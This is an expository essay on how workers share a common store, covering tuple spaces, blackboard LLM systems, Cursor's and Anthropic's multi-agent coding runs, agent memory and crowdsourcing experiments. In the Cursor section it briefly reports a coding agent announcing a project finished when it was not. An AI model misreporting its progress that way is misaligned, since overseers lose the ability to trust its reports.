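In 1985 David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, described a shared store for programs that run on many machines simultaneously. Gelernter, in *Generative Communication in Linda*, calls it tuple space. A tuple is a short ordered list, such as `(task, loads, "middle spans")`, and Linda, his programming language, has three operations for handling tuples:

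- *out* adds a tuple to the space.
- *in* finds a tuple that matches a pattern and removes it.
- *read*, which later versions shorten to *rd*, finds a matching tuple and copies its contents without removing it.

A pattern can leave some positions blank. A worker who can only do load calculations asks for `(task, loads, ?)` and receives the tuple above, with "middle spans" in place of the question mark. A worker who can do anything asks for `(task, ?, ?)`. If no tuple matches, the worker waits until one appears.

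Removal is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. If two workers try to take the same task, one gets it and the other waits for another match. The workers can therefore divide up a list of tasks without a manager and without doing any of them twice.

The worker who adds a tuple does not need to know who will take it, and may have finished before the taker starts. Gelernter gives the example of a network in which each idle computer waits for a job. A program adds a job to the space, and any idle computer can take it. If all the computers are busy, the job stays there until one is free. With a small change, the program can put a computer's number in the tuple so that only that computer will match, or leave the number open so that any computer will. The same store can thus support both volunteering and assignment.

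When several task tuples match a worker's request, Linda picks one arbitrarily, so an urgent task could wait behind a trivial one. A task also disappears from the space when a worker takes it. If that worker then crashes, the task is lost unless another program kept a copy. Because the space keeps no record of taken tasks, a group that wants its work recorded needs a separate log of who took what.

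Waiting can be useful, though. If the engineer had told the ninth worker to *read* a confirmed steel grade before computing the load, the ninth would have waited until the fourth posted one. But the engineer would have had to know that the grade needed confirming.

### Two edits to one entry

Suppose an entry in the bridge store lists the extra weight the bridge can carry as 60 tonnes. The second worker learns that the city will add an 8-tonne water main, and the seventh learns that it will fit 5 tonnes of new railings. Both subtract their figure from the entry at about the same time, which should leave 47 tonnes.

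Without protection, both read 60. The second writes 52, then the seventh overwrites it with 55, so the entry no longer accounts for the water main. Two common methods prevent this. With a lock, a worker reserves the entry before reading it, and everybody else has to wait. With optimistic checking, anybody can read the entry, but the store rejects a worker's write if the entry has changed since that worker read it.

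| Step | No protection | Lock | Optimistic checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second worker reads | 60 | Locks the entry, reads 60 | 60 (version 7) |
| Seventh worker tries to read | 60 | Has to wait | 60 (version 7) |
| Second worker writes | 52 | 52, then unlocks it | 52 (version 8) |
| Seventh worker continues | Writes 55 | Reads 52, writes 47 | Tries to write 55; the store refuses |
| Seventh worker tries again | | | Reads 52, writes 47 (version 9) |
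| Final figure | 55 (wrong) | 47 | 47 |

Linda's *in* and *out* can work as a lock. The second worker uses *in* to remove the tuple containing 60, subtracts 8, and uses *out* to add a tuple containing 52. Meanwhile, the seventh worker has to wait because there is no tuple to remove.

Locks waste time when a worker holds one for long, and a worker that crashes may never release its lock. Optimistic checking avoids the waiting, but a worker has to repeat some work if the store rejects its change. Repeating a subtraction takes almost no time, but an AI agent that has spent an hour rewriting a long entry may have to redo much of that work.

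Both methods protect only against clashes over the same entry. The fifth worker assumed that builders would remove the asphalt, while the sixth assumed it would stay. The resulting answers could be stored in separate entries, where neither method would catch the conflict.

A stricter form of optimistic checking would cover a worker's whole read set, so the store would refuse the ninth worker's load figure if any entry the ninth had used had since changed. If the ninth had used the steel grade and the fourth corrected it before the ninth finished, the refusal would alert the ninth to the problem even if nobody had seen the connection. The asphalt would still go unnoticed, because neither worker had read an entry about it. The check should cover only the entries the worker used, because if it covered the whole store, every unrelated edit would cause a refusal.

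### Volunteers and assigned helpers

A planner that assigns tasks can make sure that they do not overlap and that someone takes on each important one. Assigning them well requires knowing what each worker can do. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* that expecting a planner to have this knowledge is often unrealistic, and they tested whether workers do better if they can volunteer for tasks.

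The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, used questions whose answers depended on a few files in a large, untidy collection. An AI model first sorted the files into groups by name, and each group got its own helper agent, which studied a sample of the files in advance. Another helper could search the web. The main agent had up to ten steps to write a program that computed the answer.

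In one version, the main agent chose helpers and assigned them tasks. In the other, it posted a request on a board, such as a description of the data columns it was looking for, and each helper decided whether it could help. In one published example, three of eight helpers replied, and together their replies covered every file needed to answer the question. A main agent assigning the work would have had to pick out those three itself.

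Volunteering gave better average scores across three sets of questions with all four models:

| Model | Main agent assigns | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The advantage of volunteering tended to be larger for bigger collections. On astronomy questions, where the collection had 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.5% with assignment and 18.0% with volunteering. But with Claude 4 Opus, assignment did better on environmental and legal questions.

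In a sample of 50 questions, volunteering cost about 1.8 times as much per question as assignment because it used more tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting more helpers rather than from letting them choose. The researchers could have separated these effects by letting the assigning agent spend the same amount, for instance on asking more helpers each time.

The experiment also provides little evidence about sharing findings. Salemi and colleagues had the helpers put their replies on a separate board that only the main agent could read, so that the helpers would not influence one another. The main agent still wrote all the requests and the final program. On the bridge, this design would help if the ninth worker asked whether anyone had evidence that the middle spans differed from the drawings. The fourth worker could then volunteer the repair record, but would stay silent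 if the ninth had no reason to ask.

### Choosing who acts next

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that is closer to Hearsay-II and whose agents do read each other's work. For each question, the system creates several experts on the subject. It also has agents with permanent roles, including a planner, a critic, a cleaner that removes redundant messages, and a decider that judges whether the group is ready to answer.

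An AI model serves as the control unit. In each round it reads the question, the whole board and short descriptions of the agents, then selects which agents should act. Each selected agent reads the board and adds a message. The process repeats until the decider gives an answer or four rounds have passed. If a conflict-resolver agent finds two messages that contradict each other, it can have their writers discuss the contradiction in a private part of the board and post new messages. Unlike locks, this can catch contradictions between separate entries, as long as they are visible in what the agents have written.

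On six sets of questions testing knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the system averaged 81.68%. Chateval, the best of the other multi-agent systems with a fixed way of working, averaged 80.56%. The two scored the same on two of the six sets, and most of the system's lead came from difficult science questions and from MATH, a set of competition problems. A single model answering step by step averaged 80.09%, less than two points below the system.

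On MATH, that single model scored 76.4%, against 72.8% for the group. This was partly because each agent in the group was randomly assigned either Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. The group scored 78.6% when every agent used Qwen, slightly better than Qwen alone. With only Llama agents, it scored 58.4%, against 62.2% for Llama alone. These are open models from 2024, and stronger ones may need less supervision or use a board better.

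Han and Zhang also removed the control unit and let each agent decide for itself whether to respond to the board, which is a direct test of whether the manager helps. Accuracy hardly changed. It rose from 85.17% to 85.52% on general knowledge and from 72.60% to 72.80% on MATH, and fell from 54.04% to 53.53% on the science questions. But the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens without the control unit, probably because each agent had to read the board to find out whether it was needed.

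Letting agents volunteer also cost more in Salemi and colleagues' system, but there it improved the answers, probably because the main agent did not know what was in each helper's files. The control unit, by contrast, could read everything the agents had written and a description of each one's expertise. A manager can choose well when it has the relevant facts. The engineer on the bridge had not seen the repair records, and so was more like the main agent.

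The agents had less trouble knowing when to stop. When Han and Zhang raised the limit from four rounds to eight, the agents still used fewer than four on average. The extra rounds helped on MATH but lowered scores on the other two datasets.

### Dividing effort between rival approaches

Agents that only react to the board can also spend too long on a poor idea because it was there first. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier blackboard systems, including the two above, and adds a planner to prevent the problem. The system writes programs for coding competitions. Its shared board stores possible strategies, test cases and notes on failed attempts, so work on one draft can use what the system learned from another.

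The planner treats each draft as a branch of a tree and chooses which branch to develop next. It gives a branch the score

*x̄* + *C* √(ln(*N* + 1) / *n*),

where *x̄* is the average reward from that branch so far, *n* is the number of times the planner has tried it, *N* is the number of times it has visited the point where the branches divide, and *C* sets how much weight to give to branches it has rarely tried. The reward depends mostly on whether the program passes its tests.

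Suppose *C* is 1 and the planner has visited this point ten times. It has tried one draft nine times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another once, with a reward of 0.4. The first scores about 0.6 + 0.52 = 1.12, and the second about 0.4 + 1.55 = 1.95, where the second number in each sum is a bonus. The planner will probably try the second draft again, although its result was worse, because one attempt is little evidence. As a draft's attempts add up, its bonus shrinks and its average reward matters more.

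Wei and colleagues compared ARIADNE with three other multi-agent systems, allowing each the same number of submissions. On the 13 problems from a 2025 regional programming contest in Shenyang, ARIADNE solved seven within five attempts, and the best of the others solved five. The figures were again seven and five on a contest in Fujian. A lead of two problems in each contest is small, and it could come from the board, the planner or the way the agents repair code, because the systems differ in much more than whether they have a planner.

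Coding contests also suit this kind of planner because tests quickly measure how good a draft is. An engineer assessing a bridge rarely gets a numerical reward after each step.

### Equal agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried self-organisation on a much larger scale. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes experiments in which hundreds of agents worked on one project. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later article by Lin, explains in more detail why the company kept changing the design. Both are Cursor's own accounts.

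At first the agents had equal status. They used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress, and a lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. But agents kept the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got only as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

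Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic checking. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making a whole feature work. Neither locks nor optimistic checking could fix that, since both only control access to the file.

Cursor next separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the system had to wait for the slowest worker, and a plan made entirely in advance could not adapt to what the workers discovered. Cursor therefore merged the planner and executor into one agent that planned continuously. That agent had too many jobs. It stopped working at random, did tasks itself instead of delegating them, and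 announced the project was finished when it was not.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and does no coding. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Planners create tasks without knowing which workers will take them, much as in Linda. Each worker has its own copy of the code, does not communicate with other workers, and finishes by sending its planner a report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings.

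Cursor therefore kept some self-selection. It also kept a shared store, because all the workers' changes went into the same code repository. But it stopped letting equal agents decide among themselves what the project needed. A planner would again have to pass on news of the weaker steel.

Cursor also removed some central control. It had added an integrator to check and combine everybody's changes, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for that one agent. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused delays, because one small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final pass to correct them.

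In its main test, the system spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code, peaking at around 1,000 saved changes an hour. Lin acknowledges that the code was imperfect and not meant for outside use. A hierarchy can therefore keep many agents busy, but these figures don't measure the quality of the software. The posts don't compare the designs on the same task with the same budget. Cursor also changed its models and instructions during the research, and Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them.

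### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

A few weeks later, Anthropic reported a success without a planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote the compiler that Yan later cited as evidence that many agents can work on code. This is also a company's account of an experiment with its own model, Claude Opus 4.6.

To claim a task, an agent adds a text file to a shared folder called `current_tasks`, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents try to claim the same task, Git, the software that combines their changes, makes the second choose another. When an agent finishes, it merges in the other agents' recent changes, submits its own and deletes the claim. A new session then starts with no memory of the last one. The agents communicate only through what they leave in the repository, including notes on progress and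 failed approaches. They usually pick whatever problem seems most obvious.

Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a compiler that could build a working version of Linux, for just under $20,000. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, though its output was inefficient and new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. His review is independent evidence about the compiler, but it doesn't establish whether claim files were the best way to organise the agents.

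Cursor's equal agents and Carlini's both claimed tasks in a shared store, so the method alone does not explain why only Cursor's got stuck. Cursor's agents all had to change the same file, whereas in Carlini's project, claiming one task did not stop other agents from claiming different ones. Carlini also used a different model and fewer agents than Cursor's larger runs. Probably the most important difference was that Carlini had hundreds of separate tests. Each failing test gave an agent a task, and the agent could check whether it had succeeded without asking anyone.

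That advantage disappeared when the agents tried to compile the core of Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler he knew worked. He had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and used the new compiler only for the rest. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, further runs could narrow down the cause. Different agents could then find and fix different bugs at the same time.

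Nobody assigned tasks to the agents, but Carlini had done a manager's most difficult job, finding a way to divide the work. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another round of tests. The fifth and sixth workers' answers about the asphalt were a similar pair, but the engineer had no test to run on them.

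## How much of a store a worker with little context can use

Like Carlini's agents, many workers on a divided task can build on earlier work only by reading the store. They may have only ten minutes, or a limited working memory, and the store may already be long when they arrive. A finding in the store helps them only if they come across it and see that it matters.

### The cost of reading everything

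Suppose the twelve workers on the bridge work in ten rounds, and each posts a 200-word entry per round. The store grows by 12 × 200 = 2,400 words a round and reaches 24,000 words. If every worker reads the whole store after each round, each reads 2,400 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 132,000 words, and the group reads 1,584,000. If the store instead shows each worker only ten entries a round, the group reads 12 × 10 × 10 × 200 = 240,000 words, less than a sixth as much.

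Most of the larger figure comes from rereading. Workers who remember the earlier rounds need to read only the new entries, which come to 288,000 words for the group. A limit of ten entries saves these workers little reading, but it saves far more for newcomers and for AI agents that start each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

The saving also grows with the number of workers. With *n* workers, *w* words per entry and *T* rounds, the group reads *n*²*wT*(*T* + 1)/2 words in total if every worker reads the whole store each round, and 10*nwT* words if each reads ten entries a round. Doubling the number of workers quadruples the first total but only doubles the second.

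A person reading 240 words a minute would need 100 minutes to read the finished 24,000-word store once. Many AI models can take in that much text at once, so for them the problem is more often the expense of reading it, or failing to notice the important line.

### Five ways to read less

A store can reduce reading in several ways, and each could hide the weaker steel from the ninth worker.

| Method | What the ninth worker reads | How it could miss the steel |
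|---|---|---|
| Levels | A short overview, with details to open if needed | The overview lists the 1961 repair as routine |
| Subscriptions | New entries on topics it has chosen | It follows "loads", and the finding is under "repairs" |
| Search | Entries that match its query | It trusts the drawings and never searches for steel |
| Summaries | A condensed version of the store | The summary mentions the repair but leaves out the grade |
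| To-do lists | Jobs that need attention | Nobody has set up a check of repairs against drawings |

To use levels, subscriptions or search, the ninth worker has to know where to look. Summaries and to-do lists depend instead on whoever writes them, or the rules for them, knowing what that worker needs.

*General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) defines the ideal more exactly as the shortest context that lets an agent do its task as well as possible. This is a sensible target, but a memory system has to choose the context before anyone knows how well the agent will do with it. For example, the best context for the ninth worker includes one line about steel, even though its instructions do not mention steel.

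Summaries become riskier when a system summarises them again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that after enough rounds an agent is left with a generic version of its history that fails on edge cases. An unusual repair to two spans is the kind of detail that would be lost. The survey recommends keeping the full raw records as well, and each line of the summary could link to the entries it summarises.

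### Ten minutes each

Ought's Relay Programming experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, tested how well people could continue a stranger's work. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then handed it to somebody who had not seen it. The players left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

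The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the relay, volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle across all 40, but the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

One participant described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That job fitted into ten minutes and did not require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

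Players began to put labels in square brackets and cross out old ideas so that the next person could tell what to skip. Some spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out next steps. One of the organisers wanted software that let players hide details until somebody needed them. He also came to think that people dividing a problem should first decide what each part will return to the person who asked for it.

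Good notes would not have solved every problem. One wrong line of code remained at the end of the longest chain, which had 41 players. The players had ten minutes each and struggled to find a bug in such a large program. But on another puzzle, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

The organisers reported that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but cautioned that they had not compared the two rigorously and that players might have improved with practice at dividing puzzles and coordinating. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of puzzle. One organiser later added that the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software might have caused the difficulty. The experiment did not test a better-organised document, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from reading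 the document.

Aghayi and LaToza made a more careful comparison in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*. They had 28 developers work on a small online-shopping program for four hours. Half, chosen at random, worked alone on ordinary tasks from an issue tracker. The others worked in crowds of seven on very short tasks, each with a description of everything the developer needed to know about one function.

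Developers in the crowds took 44 minutes to finish their first contribution, and those working alone took 164. Each crowd developer got less done per hour, by a factor of 1.3, and a panel of reviewers found no significant difference in code quality. Some of the faster start must come from the smaller first task and the programming environment, which was already set up. The study also left out the effort of designing the work so that it could be divided like this, whereas the relay players had to do that designing themselves, ten minutes at a time.

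### A trip planned from a to-do list

Work is harder to split into small, self-contained tasks when every part of the answer affects the others. In a plan for a day trip, a longer museum visit leaves less time for lunch, and moving lunch changes the route. In *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*, Zhang, Law and colleagues (2012) gave this kind of planning to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Their system, Mobi, showed every worker the same itinerary, map and list of all the ideas so far, and let them change anything.

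Several features reduced how much workers had to read. Workers could filter ideas by hashtag, and when somebody began typing a new idea, a search box showed similar ones that already existed. The system also checked the itinerary after each change and put any problems at the top of the list. If the traveller wanted exactly one lunch and the plan had none, the system showed a to-do item that noted this and suggested adding one. Workers marked each activity with the traveller's own categories, so the software only had to count the activities in each category and didn't have to understand what lunch was.

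Zhang and colleagues tested the to-do items by having workers plan trips to eight American cities, each trip once with the items and once without. They paid 15 cents for each small contribution. The plans first met all the traveller's numerical requirements after an average of 16.5 contributions with the to-do items and 39.5 without them. These averages understate the difference, because in some cities the workers without to-do items still hadn't met every requirement when the experiment ended.

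People also made good use of what they found in the store. In the version with to-do items, 72% of workers' edits to existing ideas were to somebody else's idea. In New York, 17 people suggested 35 activities. The final plan used 11 activities, including ideas from six of those people, and cost $9.60.

Both versions had the shared itinerary, so the experiment measures the benefit of the to-do items, not of the store itself. It suggests that workers who can already see everything still benefit from a prompt about what needs doing. In Chicago, without the to-do items, someone's edit made the plan fail a requirement it had already met, and nobody fixed it for a long time.

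Mobi could only check requirements that somebody had stated. In a second study, ten people used it to plan real trips. All of them said the plan met most or all of their requirements, but one complained that the day was far too full, and another was too young for the wine activity, which they hadn't thought to mention beforehand. When the researchers added two travellers' complaints as to-do items, workers dealt with them after only a few more contributions.

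On the bridge, the engineer could require every span to have a confirmed steel grade, and the software could list the spans that lacked one. The ninth worker would then see the fourth's finding without anyone reading the whole store. A requirement to keep or remove the asphalt consistently would also help, but somebody would have to think of it first.

### Software that keeps the overview

In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Hahn, Chang and colleagues argue that projects such as Wikipedia depend too heavily on the few people who keep the big picture in mind. They wanted software to build that picture from many small contributions, and no worker in their system saw the whole.

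*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes a system in which people hired on Mechanical Turk each looked for information on one small part of a question, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. A machine-learning program grouped what they found, and the system used the groups to create new assignments and structure the final article. The outline therefore came from the findings, whereas a supervisor who writes the outline first has to choose the sections before knowing much about the subject.

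The team tested the system on 11 questions, and each article cost about $100. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison pages from the web, which included the top five Google results. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that the reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk, and that the only exceptions to their preference were two travel questions. The researchers suggested this was because travel websites already put a lot of effort into their pages.

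These results show that people who each see a small part can produce a coherent article when software organises their work. The articles were compared with existing web pages, not with the work of a crowd that shared an overview, so the results don't show whether seeing more would have helped or harmed. People had also already answered the questions online. Grouping similar advice about drains is easier than noticing that a line about steel in the repair records changes a calculation about trams, since the line and the calculation may share few words.

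### Full histories, summaries and gaps

AI agents face the same problem with their own notes. In each turn, a coding agent reasons about what to do, uses a tool such as a file reader, and sees the output. All of this stays in its history, which the model has to process again at the next turn. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of handling that history on 500 real software problems. The first kept everything. The second used a model to periodically summarise older turns, leaving the last ten intact. The third replaced tool output more than ten turns old with a short note that it was missing, but kept the agent's reasoning and actions.

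| Model | Full history | Summaries | Old output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 16.0% ($0.50) | 15.0% ($0.55) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.8% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 53.8% ($0.64) | 54.8% ($0.61) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 36.0% ($0.24) | 35.6% ($0.18) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 31.4% ($0.25) | 36.4% ($0.24) |

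The percentages are problems solved, with the average cost per problem in brackets. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at greater length before acting.

Removing old output was about as good as summarising, and usually a little cheaper. Tool output made up about 84% of the text in a typical turn, so removing it saved a lot, and agents mostly needed only recent output. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods cut costs without significantly reducing the number of problems solved. This holds for the first four rows, except that summaries saved no money for Qwen3-32B with thinking. In the last row, they report that both drops in problems solved were statistically significant, so at least one model made good use of the full history.

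Summaries also made agents work for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with old output removed. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop. In a smaller test on 50 problems, removing old output first and summarising only when the history became very long cost less than either method alone.

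The right amount of output to keep depended on the software around the model. In OpenHands, another coding system, keeping only ten turns made the results much worse, and the researchers had to raise the limit to 58. They think OpenHands needed more turns because it leaves failed attempts in the history, where they take up some of the limit.

These tests are less reassuring for a shared store than they seem. An agent that has lost a file's contents still has a record of opening the file, and can presumably open it again. But the ninth worker never saw the repair records, so if the store dropped the fourth worker's evidence, the ninth would not know anything was missing. Coding also produces unusually long tool output, as the researchers acknowledge, so removing it may be more attractive there than in other work.

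### Choosing what each agent reads

When several agents share a store, a person or a program can choose which entries each agent sees. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes how builders adopted shared stores to avoid the repetition of separate memories, then found that the shared stores became cluttered. A model that can read more text at once doesn't fully solve this. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a system also has to decide whether an agent should see a particular version of an entry. An agent that read the whole bridge store might find two steel grades for the same spans and have to work out which was current.

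*RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared giving every agent the whole store with selecting entries for each agent's role, such as planning or searching. The system gives each agent a limit of between 512 and 4,096 tokens. It scores every entry for relevance to the agent's role and the current stage of the work, divides that score by the entry's length, and adds entries that fit, starting with the highest result. It then checks whether the single most relevant entry would score higher than the whole selection.

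For example, suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens. A detailed repair report has a relevance of 0.9 and takes 900 tokens. One short note has a relevance of 0.6 and takes 300 tokens, and another has a relevance of 0.5 and takes 400. The notes come first because they have more relevance per token, and the report no longer fits. The notes' total relevance of 1.1 is also higher than the report's 0.9, so the agent never sees the report.

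Selecting entries nevertheless worked better than sharing everything on all three of the main tests:

| Test | Whole store | Fixed selection for each role | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (score out of 100) | 74.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| Simulated household tasks (success rate) | 59.1% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| Simulated online shopping (score from 0 to 1) | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.653 |

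The learned selection also used 35% fewer tokens on average than sharing everything. The agents, instructions and stored entries were the same in each version, so the gain probably comes from what each agent read. Even a fixed rule for each role was better than showing every agent all the entries.

But the scorer had learned from earlier runs of the same kinds of task, where Liu and colleagues could see which entries had led to success. A firm that had assessed fifty bridges could train a scorer the same way. It would have had no such examples for its first bridge, and a scorer might have rated repair records as irrelevant to someone computing loads. The teams were also small, with three or four roles, so the results may not apply to a store with hundreds of writers.

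How much a worker needs from the others also depends on the form of the question. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied this mathematically for a long text divided among several agents. To look up one fact, each agent checks its own part and only the one that finds the answer reports it, so the amount of communication stays the same however long the text is. If the answer depends on a chain of facts, communication grows with the number of links. To find the friend of somebody's boss, for example, the agents must first learn who the boss is, then who that person's friend is. Experiments with existing language models closely matched these predictions.

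Finding the grade of steel in the middle spans is a simple lookup, so the ninth worker would need to read only one reply instead of 24,000 words. But the mathematical result assumes that every agent has the question from the start, and the ninth worker has no reason to ask it.

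## Whether a common view improves answers or spreads mistakes

A store that showed the ninth worker everything would show it the weaker steel, even if it hadn't thought to ask. It would also show it every other worker's guesses and mistakes before it had formed its own view. How much this matters depends on what information the workers already have. When each has enough to answer the question, reading each other's answers can destroy the value of their separate judgements. But if each has a different piece of the answer, somebody has to combine the pieces.

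### Nine votes or one

Suppose nine workers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge needs a new support. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when at least five of them are, and the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct answers add up to

0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90.

The group is therefore right about 90% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. If the first worker posts an answer and the other eight copy it, the group is right only when the first worker is, which is 70% of the time.

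Four copiers have the same effect as eight, because they and the first worker cast five of the nine votes, and the other four workers cannot change the result. Even two copiers reduce the group's accuracy to about 82%.

Copying also makes the group look more certain than it should. If nine independent workers, each right 70% of the time, all gave the same answer, the odds that it was right would be (0.7/0.3)<sup>9</sup>, or about 2,050 to 1. If eight of them copied the first, they would always agree, and the odds would be only 7 to 3. Someone reading the nine answers can't tell these cases apart without knowing what each worker had seen before answering.

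Keeping workers apart does not guarantee that their mistakes are unrelated. Nine isolated workers who rely on the original drawings will all assume the stronger steel. Copies of one AI model may also make the same mistake without reading each other's work.

### A piece each

Voting does not help when no worker has enough information. If four people each know one digit of a four-digit code, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the rest, and a vote among them will almost certainly fail. They can open the lock at once by sharing their digits. Similarly, the ninth worker cannot learn the steel grade by doing the load calculation more carefully.

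In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people 25 minutes to work out who would carry out an imaginary terrorist attack, and its target, country and time. There were between 69 and 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading. Each person started with two and could search for more once a minute. One part of the answer could require as many as ten clues, so solving the whole problem alone was practically impossible. People could send clues to their contacts and look at the answers those contacts had entered. The researchers paid them for each minute they had a correct answer entered, but nobody found out during the experiment which answers were correct.

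The researchers connected the 16 people in four different ways. The first network had four close groups of four, with a few links between groups. It was clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were mostly in contact with each other too. The second was also clustered, with similar groups arranged in a hierarchy. The third network replaced some of the links inside the groups with shortcuts across the network. The fourth was a ring in which each person had only two contacts.

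Clustering increased the variety of facts people found but reduced the variety of theories they produced. People in the four close groups searched no more often than people in the network with shortcuts, but they duplicated each other's clues less often because they could see what their contacts already had and looked for something else. The close groups typically produced about 35 different theories per run, about six fewer than either unclustered network. People whose contacts knew each other copied answers more often, and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong. This was true even of people who had started with the correct answer.

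On balance, the close groups earned significantly more than the ring or the network with shortcuts, because finding clues mattered most in this task. The evidence for clustering in general is weaker, since the hierarchy did not do significantly better than the network with shortcuts. People in the ring also had fewer contacts, which could partly explain their poor results.

### Why the experiments disagree

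In a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map for hidden oil and could see some of the other players' results. Groups did better when good finds reached everyone quickly. This surprised researchers because earlier computer simulations had suggested the opposite. In those, members of a fast network soon settled on a fairly good solution, while members of a slow one kept looking and eventually found a better one. Shore and colleagues think the experiment and the simulations are more consistent than they appear, because in both, members explored less when their contacts were also connected to each other.

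The tasks also differ in what people share. A player looking for oil can search alone, and every attempt gets a score, so the others can tell whether it is worth copying. In the attack problem, people must combine facts that different members have found, and they cannot tell from a theory alone whether it is right. Sharing therefore helps players copy good attempts in the oil task and helps members combine facts in the attack problem, where it also spreads untested theories.

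Whether fast or slow networks do better also depends on how people copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that fast networks do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks do better when people copy whoever has the best result. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) is consistent with the second finding. In its 16 competitions, data scientists adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, and the slower networks consistently found better solutions.

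A store that everyone reads is like the fastest and most clustered network possible, since every entry reaches everyone and everyone knows what the others have seen. If these results carry over, such a store should help workers avoid looking for the same facts twice, but leave them with fewer interpretations of those facts.

### Sharing programs that have scores

A common view is most likely to improve answers when the work is scored, because people can see which solutions are worth building on. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest to write a program that would annotate gene sequences quickly and accurately. They divided 733 members of TopCoder, a programming-contest website, into three groups with similar skills. Software scored every submission.

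In one group, everyone could immediately read the code of every submission. In another, people saw each other's scores but never the code. The third group followed the second group's rules for the first week, then in the second week could read everything from both weeks.

| | Code never shared | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
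| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group that shared throughout got the best result with less than a third as many submissions as the group that never shared. Of the 33 people in it who submitted code, 30 had read other people's, and they looked at 34 earlier solutions on average. The group also tried fewer approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani conclude from the pattern of submissions that people tended to converge on what had already worked. This did little harm because the scores steered people towards good approaches. Every approach the group used ranked in the better half of all those in the contest, judged by the best score each had achieved.

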